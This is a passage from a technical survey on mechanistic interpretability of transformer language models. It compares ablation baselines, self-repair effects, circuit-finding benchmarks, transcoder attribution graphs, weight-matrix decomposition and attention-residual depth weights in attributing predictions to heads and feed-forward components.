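| Replacement | Damage relative to the optimal constant (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
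| Average output | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Average over paired prompts | 3.2 times | 0.833 |
| Paired prompt | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The correlation of 0.590 suggests that replacing outputs with zeros exaggerates some components' importance much more than others', since a uniform ninefold exaggeration would not change the ranking. These figures pool heads and feed-forward blocks, so they don't show whether the exaggeration is greater for one type. The choice of replacement may matter less for the strongest components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the top contributors to a prediction were replaced with zeros, averages or resampled outputs, and the effects on the same predictions differed by at most seven percentage points.

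Optimal ablation also has limitations. It counts any change from the original prediction as damage, so a component that works against the right answer can score as high as one that supports it. A component that writes the same vector on every prompt, like the feed-forward network in the example, scores zero. Later layers can still react to the constant that replaces a component's output.

### Later layers that compensate

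McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied these reactions in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer and feed-forward network, they compared its direct contribution to the predicted word's logit with the total effect of replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the replacement lowered the logit by less than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to lower the logit by at least that much, since it can also disrupt later layers.

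To find out why, they recalculated the direct contributions of all the other layers after each removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late feed-forward networks, which often lower the logit of the most likely word, lowered it less after an attention layer supporting that word was removed. In the middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70 percent of the drop in logits.

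This self-repair depends on a component's position. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct contribution, while the last layers have few layers after them that could compensate for their removal. Components in the middle and at the end of the model with equal removal effects may therefore have very different direct contributions. Later attention layers did much of the compensating after removals in the earlier layers, but feed-forward networks did almost all of it after removals at layer 23.

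In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested a less drastic intervention than removing a whole layer. They removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models as the models processed ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

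Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely, even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct contributions, the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removal. No single correction factor could therefore convert direct scores into removal effects.

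### The share due to the normalization divisor

Some self-repair needs no reaction from any component, because removing a head usually shrinks the normalization divisor. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization. With $S$ and $S'$ as the divisors before and after removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ as the change in the head's direct contribution measured with the original divisor,

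$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the word's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. That is 0.19 less than the head's contribution, and this difference counts as self-repair even though no other component has changed. It is the same error that comes from freezing the divisor.

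How much the normalization divisor changes when a head is removed depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tested one late head in Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens with resampled outputs, 99 percent with averages and 100 percent with zeros. For another head in the last layer of the same model, where only normalization can change in response, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. But for one head in GPT-2 Small, all three replacements changed the divisor by similar amounts.

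Across models, when a head was removed, normalization made up for about 30 percent of its direct contribution, on average, in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating. They calculate it as a share of the head's direct contribution, though they sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair. The figure covers only heads, so it doesn't show how much of this automatic repair a feed-forward network receives.

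One suggested remedy is to freeze the normalization during removal. This would make heads and feed-forward networks more comparable, but it would also hide most of the effect of confidence neurons, which work mainly through the normalization's divisor.

### Backup and erasure

The rest of the self-repair has two very different causes, one of which is erasure, as in GELU-4L. Removing the early component also removes the later subtraction, so the logit falls by less than the direct score even though nothing has replaced the lost component. Rushing and Nanda trace much of this kind of repair to small sets of neurons. In Llama 7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last feed-forward network made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of the cases they examined.

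A backup component replaces the contribution of a removed component. Suppose component A adds 2 to the answer's logit, and component B adds 2 only when A's output is missing. The table compares this case with complete erasure, in which B subtracts whatever A adds.

| Removed | Logit with backup | Logit with erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

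In both columns, A has a direct score of 2 and a removal effect of 0. With erasure, the removal effect describes A better, because A's contribution never reaches the output. With backup, removing either component alone changes nothing, so both have a removal effect of 0, although the model needs one of them to give the answer. McGrath and colleagues use toy models of both cases to explain why direct and total effects can be unrelated.

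Removing components in pairs would distinguish the two cases, but the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two components. Joint removals also don't determine how to divide the credit. In the backup column, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1. Their direct scores are 2 for A and 0 for B, which accurately describes the original run. If both are removed and each is then restored alone, each scores 2.

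Real predictions contain this kind of redundancy. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin searched for small sets of components that still produce a model's prediction when all other components at that position are set to zero. In the GPT-2-sized model, the median set had eight of 46,080 components. Starting the search from a random set often led to a different solution. On average, the two solutions shared about 31 percent of their combined components, and a fifth of the pairs had no component in common.

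### Half of the predicted loss

Oskin also checked the direct scores. If the rest of the model did not change in response, removing the highest-scoring components would lower the predicted word's logit by exactly the sum of their contributions.

| Components removed | Actual fall as a share of the predicted fall |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% |

Oskin attributes the difference to the remaining components, which compute something else once the others are gone. The change in the divisor may account for part of it, since these figures use raw logits. For single components, the agreement was moderate, with a correlation of 0.60 between a component's share of the credit and the drop in logits when it was removed. Removing a component with less than 5 percent of the credit caused a drop of about a third of a logit, and removing one with more than 15 percent caused a drop of over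 two logits.

Raw logits were unreliable in other models. In GPT-2, the ratio of actual to predicted fall was negative, meaning that a word's logit rose when the components that most supported it were removed. The predicted word's typical logit in GPT-2 is −77.8, so something must push the logits of all likely words far down. Suppose a component lowers every word's logit by 1.5 but adds 0.5 to the right one. Removing the component raises the right word's logit by 1 and its competitors' by 1.5. Judged by the raw logit, the component seems to have worked against the right word, but removing it reduces that word's lead over its competitors by 0.5.

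Oskin therefore measures the margin, the predicted word's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. The last column of the next table shows how often a removal moved the raw logit and the margin in opposite directions, at the median number of components removed.

| Model | Typical logit of the predicted word | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −77.8 | 39% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 5.3 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.6 | 5% |
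| Oskin's GPT-2-sized model | 12.3 | 3% |

The margin cancels any change that adds the same amount to every word's logit, but it doesn't cancel the effect of a smaller divisor, which multiplies the logits. As Rushing and Nanda point out, with $S/S' = 1.02$ a lead of 10 logits grows by 0.2.

Removal also shows that direct scores favor late layers. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice the direct credit of the earlier half, but removing the later half's top 16 components changed only slightly more predictions than removing the earlier half's. Per unit of credit, removals in the later half changed about half as many predictions (a ratio of 0.53, or 0.65 for the top 64 components). Oskin did not find the same result in every model. Counting changed predictions is a coarse measure, because a word can lose most of its margin and still be the top prediction.

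### Exact removal in benchmarks

Benchmarks can show whether the effects of single removals predict what happens when many parts are missing at once. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues built circuits from several rankings of the connections between components, one based on exact activation patching of each connection and others on gradient estimates. The first three columns of results show the average distance between the circuits' behavior and the full model's, so lower is better. The last column, for a model they trained to contain a known circuit, shows the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better.

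| Ranking of connections | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average output | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
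| Integrated gradients, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Exact patching is the best method for GPT-2, but elsewhere it does much worse than the gradient estimates, and for the known circuit it does worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they used fewer examples, and the effects of replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together. The backup example illustrates the second reason. Removing components one at a time ranks A and B last, so a circuit based on that ranking would leave out both and lose the answer.

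The choice of replacement also affects the comparison. On GPT-2, attribution patching does far better with contrasting prompts than with averages or optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses contrasting prompts. On the known circuit, where the correct answer is fixed in advance, contrasting prompts do slightly worse than the other two, so their advantage on GPT-2 may come partly from matching the test.

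*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used the same tests. A method that removes whole paths from input to output had a distance of 0.02 on name completion in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen2.5. Averaging three gradient-based rankings gave a distance of 0.02 in both models. This again suggests that a more exact intervention on one part does not necessarily give a better ranking of many parts.

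These scores combine heads and feed-forward networks. The tests in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* allow a rough comparison of the two if one splits the combined figure for factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into the confidence that remains during removal and the confidence that returns during restoration.

| Ranking | Confidence remaining | Confidence restored |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.8 | 27.6 |
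| Heads only, by size of activation | 0.7 | 93.4 |
| Neurons only, by size of activation | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 81.4 |

Heads and neurons look equally important when they are removed, because the model fails quickly without the most active of either. Restoring those heads recovers nearly everything, but restoring those neurons recovers no more than restoring a random selection. We can't tell from either result how many neurons matter as much as one head. Zeroing the most active neurons may damage the model in general, not just its recall of the fact. If the heads stay at zero while the neurons are restored, no information can reach the last token from the rest of the prompt, so restoring the neurons would recover little however important they were.

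Oskin checks for general damage by dividing the fall in the predicted word's logit by the average change in all other words' logits. This ratio was 5.5 after removing the 64 components that contributed most to the predicted word, and 2.7 after removing the 64 most active components. Reporting the ratio alongside the removal effect would make comparisons between heads and neurons more informative.

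### What removal can settle

If replacing a head's output lowers the margin under several kinds of replacement, that is good evidence that the prediction depends on the head, even if its direct score is zero. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence that the head doesn't matter, because other components may take over its role when it is removed.

Removal can also identify the most important components fairly well. Rushing and Nanda argue that choosing a circuit only requires deciding which components belong in it. A few components matter far more than the others and self-repair is usually incomplete, so even a large error in their measured effects rarely changes that decision. The argument does not apply to components near the cut-off, or when self-repair is complete.

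Removal can't determine what share of a prediction a head and a feed-forward network each supplied, because the effects of single removals don't generally add up. Removing either of two components that back each other up has no effect, while removing either factor of a product can have as large an effect as removing both. A removal test can show at most which of the two components the model can more easily do without, given the same replacement and the same output measure. That order is fairly trustworthy if it stays the same whether the removed output is replaced with zeros, averages or activations from paired prompts. If it reverses, as it did for "Mary" and "Paul", one has to decide whether a component should get credit for what it writes on every prompt before ranking the two.

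## Can a model be rewritten so that its components share one form?

The methods described so far translate a model's components into a common format without changing the model, so the comparison depends on the rules of translation. Some researchers instead rewrite the model so that its components share one form. Heimersheim did this on a small scale by removing normalization from GPT-2, as did Baroni and colleagues.

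### Attention and feed-forward networks as lookups

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed reading a feed-forward network as a memory made of keys and values. Each neuron has a key (its column of $W_1$) and a value (its row of $W_2$). The network compares the token's vector with every key, and the better the match, the more of that neuron's value it adds to the output. An attention head does something similar with tokens in place of neurons. Chen and colleagues write both as

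$$\text{component}(x) = \phi(S)\,U = \sum_i \phi(S)_i\, U_i$$

| | Attention head | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Entries $i$ | tokens the head can attend to | neurons |
| Match scores $S$ | queries times keys, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ | $x W_1$ |
| Function $\phi$ | softmax | ReLU or GELU |
| Values $U$ | each token's vector times $W_V W_O$ | rows of $W_2$ |

The formula is exact, so using it loses no fidelity. But attention heads and feed-forward networks still differ in two ways. In a head, the softmax ensures that a higher score for one token lowers the weights of the others, whereas a feed-forward network applies its activation function to each neuron separately. A head also computes its keys and values from the text, while a feed-forward network uses the same ones for every text.

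Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, holds the weights $\phi(S)$ at their values from the actual run and passes credit backward from the predicted word. Each component starts with its direct logit attribution, and two steps then repeat until all the credit reaches the input tokens. The first step divides a component's credit $I$ among its entries:

$$I_i = I \cdot \frac{\phi(S)_i\, (U_i \cdot d)}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k\, (U_k \cdot d)}$$

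The direction $d$ starts as the predicted word's output direction and is then the vector that the component's block wrote. The second step divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it, in proportion to what each added, as relevance propagation does in a linear layer.

UNPACK still passes credit through attention and feed-forward networks differently. When a head attends to a token, UNPACK gives a third of that token's credit to the components that built the query, a third to those that built the key and a third to those that built the value. A neuron's value is a fixed row of $W_2$, which no earlier component built, so all of the neuron's credit goes to the components that activated it. The equal thirds are a convention, and Chen and colleagues used them in all their tests, so the tests don't show how much the results depend on them.

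The shared form also doesn't make the weights $\phi(S)$ a measure of importance. When Chen and colleagues assigned credit using only these weights, the first token of GPT-2's name-completion prompts, an attention sink, received 28.9 percent of the positive credit and ranked first on 32 percent of the prompts. With the formula above, which includes the values, it received 18.8 percent and never ranked first.

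### What UNPACK's scores predict

UNPACK also scores the connections between components. To test these scores, Chen and colleagues added up each component's influence on the match scores of all later attention heads and, separately, of all later feed-forward networks. They then subtracted the component's vector from the input of either those heads or those networks and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The rank correlations below are for five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

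| Components compared | Influence on attention | Influence on feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|
| Within one layer | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| All layers together | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

A high correlation between scores and removal effects within each layer does not justify comparing scores across layers. Suppose three components in an early layer have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and removal effects of 10, 20 and 30, while three in a late layer have scores of 4, 5 and 6 and effects of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect within each layer but −0.54 across all six components.

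The scores did better than this in practice, as the second row of the table shows. But part of the correlation across layers may arise because more later components read from an early component, which tends to raise both its total score and the damage from cutting it off. The researchers also chose five components per layer spread across the range of scores, which makes the order easier to predict than in a random sample.

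UNPACK also recovers known connections. In 2023, Wang and colleagues mapped how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name and identified whether each connection runs through a head's queries, keys or values. UNPACK correctly linked the heads that suppress the repeated name to the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output, ranking them first among the inputs to the queries but tenth among the inputs to the keys. For all three connections tested, the expected type of head appeared in at least 95 percent of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better.

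These rankings leave out the model's first layer, layer 0, whose components get high credit whatever the task. To show this, Chen and colleagues compared the original prompts with control prompts in which no name repeats, so that there is nothing to suppress. They traced the credit that enters the suppressing heads:

| Source of the credit | Name repeats | No name repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 (detects repeated names) | 4.4% | 0.2% |
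| Layer 0, head 11 | 13.9% | 14.4% |

The control shows that the layer-0 head's contribution has little to do with the task, although on the original prompts alone it seems three times as important as the head that detects the repetition. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias. Not every task has such a control. On Hanna and colleagues' task about end years, the expected components ranked in the top four without the first layer, but three of the four groups fell to about tenth place with it included.

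The unified form scores input words only slightly more accurately than Ferrando and Voita's proximity rule. In the word-removal test on 300 sentences, the gap between removing the least and the most important words first was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for the proximity rule, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP.

### Replacing the feed-forward networks

UNPACK describes the original components differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace some of them. They train a transcoder, a wider network that predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input while keeping only a few of its units active. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

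$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$, JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ estimates the feed-forward output.

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the normalization divisors. They also add an error term at every token and layer, equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the estimate. The features then affect each other linearly, and the researchers can draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all the routes between them through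 attention heads and residual connections. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so they are commensurable with each other.

The graph has features in place of neurons, and attention heads appear only as part of the connection weights $w$, so the graph does not make heads comparable with neurons.

Edges into different features are in different units because each edge is part of its receiving feature's input. To measure a feature's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, divide it by the total for the receiving node, and multiply these shares along every path. Rollout relies on the same assumption. Taking absolute values also gives inputs of 10 and −9 the same shares as inputs of 10 and 9, though the first pair nearly cancels. The scores are still informative. Across pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the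 effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one.

Two scores measure how much of the computation the features cover. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the output that does not pass through an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error terms. The figures are for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each version.

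| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

Even in the better version, 39 percent of the influence passes through at least one error term, which the graph does not explain. Newer designs make modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets one limit of 360 active features per token across all layers combined, instead of a fixed limit for each layer. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

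The cross-layer version has shorter paths partly because it merges repeated steps. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. That makes the graph easier to read, but it no longer shows which layers did the computation. If the original model strengthens "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents that process, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

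With the error terms, the rewritten model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on the prompt for which the researchers computed them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match holds because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss, so it is not evidence of accuracy. Without error terms or frozen attention, the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same most likely next word in 50 percent of cases. (The test used words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.)

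Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to features in the rewritten model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and the researchers suspect that the frozen divisors are the cause. A direct effect in the graph is therefore more reliable than one that passes through many layers.

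*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with alternatives built from the model's own neurons. Transcoders fell between two of these alternatives at approximating each feed-forward output, but were substantially worse than all of them at preserving the whole model's predictions. Transcoders also require a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 H100 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter one.

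### Bringing attention back

Freezing attention leaves out what determines where a head attends. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are exact but do not account for features' impact on the attention patterns. CP-LRP likewise gives features no credit for this impact.

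Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. If the vectors of the attending token $i$ and the attended token $j$ are sums of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$, the raw attention score splits into one term for each pair:

$$(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top = \sum_a \sum_b (f_a W_Q)(g_b W_K)^\top$$

The terms, together with the biases and the part of each vector that the features miss, add up to the score. For "Sally", the largest terms paired features that look for names, or for names of aunts and uncles, with matching features on that word. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

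They also record how much each head contributes to an edge. This matters when the same features have different effects through different heads. Haiku uses one set of heads to carry information from "banana" to the color word when asked whether a banana is yellow, and a different set when asked whether it is red. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds up all the heads would show similar "banana" features behind both answers.

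This method loses some of the linearity that transcoders provided. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues use a separate set of features for the residual stream at each layer. Edges then cross at most one layer, but those that pass through a feed-forward network are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Two alternatives led to larger reconstruction errors, and error terms dominated the graph.

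The pairwise terms also explain raw scores, not attention weights. A score of 5 gives a token 99 percent of the weight if the only other token has a score of 0, but less than 1 percent if the other has a score of 10. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all the tokens by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the competing tokens that matter. A pair's contribution to an attention score is also in a different unit from a feature's contribution to another feature, so the two can't be ranked together.

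Other researchers change the units of attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which queries and keys interact into small, interpretable parts and attributes attention scores to them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a substitute for a whole attention layer. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer, but each writes along a single direction and only a few are active for each token. The paper likens Lorsa to a transcoder that reads several positions at once.

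That comes close to one form for both types of component, although groups of Lorsa heads share queries and keys that closely resemble those of the original heads. Lorsa therefore simplifies what attention outputs more than how it selects tokens. Many of Lorsa's parameters also end up unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) greatly reduced this problem with a better initialization.

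*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 itself so that most of its attention connections are inactive. Accounting for 90 percent of the attribution between features then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. The explanations are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

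### Splitting the weight matrices

Attention and feed-forward networks both store what they have learned in matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take these matrices as the common material and split every one into parts of the same kind:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder, $\Delta$, is what the parts miss. The researchers split the 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and output matrices. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and 205 of them were needed at an average position.

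A second network estimates each part's importance at every position, from 0 to 1. Training requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant parts is weakened or removed, including the combinations that an adversarial search finds most damaging. This is stricter than testing only the removal of all unimportant parts at once. If one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit, so both count as important. If two parts can each substitute for the other, at least one must count as important, but the rule doesn't determine which. A part with an importance of 0 may therefore be as capable as one with an importance of 1.

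The next table shows how much fidelity the decomposition loses. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text as well as the decomposed model does.

| Parts used, without the remainder | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant parts removed | 2.94 | 12% |

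The parts together almost reproduce the model, but the important ones alone predict text only as well as a model with an eighth of the training. The gap is larger under an adversarial search for the most harmful combination of parts to remove. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40.2 after 320. Removing the wrong combination of parts that count as unimportant can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but argue that complete robustness would rule out some good decompositions.

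The method allows a single part to span several attention heads, and every query and key part in the model's second layer does so. One query part and one key part together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query part sharply reduced that attention. A ranking of heads would have divided this mechanism among them.

Parts of the same kind can still have scores on different scales. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the strength of the interaction between a query part and a key part is "not directly comparable across heads", because each head has its own softmax. They therefore subtract the head's average from each score and divide by the head's standard deviation. The result shows whether an interaction is strong for its head, but not whether it affects the model more than an interaction in another head.

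Counting parts is also not enough to compare this method with transcoders. A transcoder feature replaces a step through two matrices, while a part belongs to a single matrix, and a cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active units per module, active units per feed-forward output and total active parameters. Their method needed fewer units for the same accuracy by all three counts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objective, although theirs was less sensitive to a mismatch between training and testing.

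Removing a part amounts to replacing its output with zeros, so working on weights still involves a choice of replacement, although they argue that it avoids one. On a prompt that requires a closing bracket, removing one output part from the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction, while removing all the others on that prompt's graph only lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. The researchers think the first part mainly sets the typical size of later activations. The effect of removing it is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to this particular answer.

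Splitting the matrices doesn't simplify the nonlinear functions between them. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to connect the parts, but gradients underestimate effects through a saturated softmax, so query and key parts can again be underrated compared with value parts. Choosing which parts to include is also difficult. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts were enough to raise this to 0.895, so they could be mistaken for a complete explanation. When the researchers required the graph to withstand adversarial removals, it needed 150 parts, and the probability still fell to 0.443 under such removals.

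### Explicit weights over depth

Some new models include explicit weights for how much each layer draws on earlier ones, so researchers no longer have to infer them. In attention residuals, the Kimi team's alternative to the plain residual sum, the input to layer $l$ is a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives it as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \text{softmax}_i\big(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

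where $v_0$ is the token's embedding, each later $v_i$ is the output of one layer, and $q_l$ is a learned vector. A cheaper version first adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and then weights the blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this version.

The weights look like a common scale, because attention and feed-forward layers both have them and they always sum to 1. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether they measure importance in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model had to look up a value in a short list and choose among four answers. For each group of sources, Javadov set the group's weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell.

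| Source | Weight in attention layers | Fall when removed there | Weight in feed-forward layers | Fall when removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

The embedding has about the same weight in both types of layer, but removing it has almost 50 times as much effect in the feed-forward layers. In those layers, removing the embedding also has five times the effect of removing the current block, although the embedding has less than half the weight. The most recent finished block has close to a tenth of the weight in both types of layer, but removing it has almost no effect.

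Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same software, with weights that followed a fixed schedule. The current block received 84 percent of the weight for every text. These weights could be displayed as easily as the trained ones, but they contained no information about what the model had learned. Explicit weights can therefore help explain a model's computation only if the model was trained with them.

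The gap between weight and effect may be smaller than it appears in the table. Javadov averaged the weights over all layers at the last token, and only for correctly answered questions, whereas the removals applied to every position and every question. Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the first third of the layers, so an average over all layers doesn't show where its weight matters. Vector length may also contribute to the gap, as it does for ordinary attention weights. The formula normalizes each vector before comparing it with $q_l$ but adds the vector at its original length, so the weights alone don't show how much each source adds. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, layer by layer, would show how much of the gap remains.
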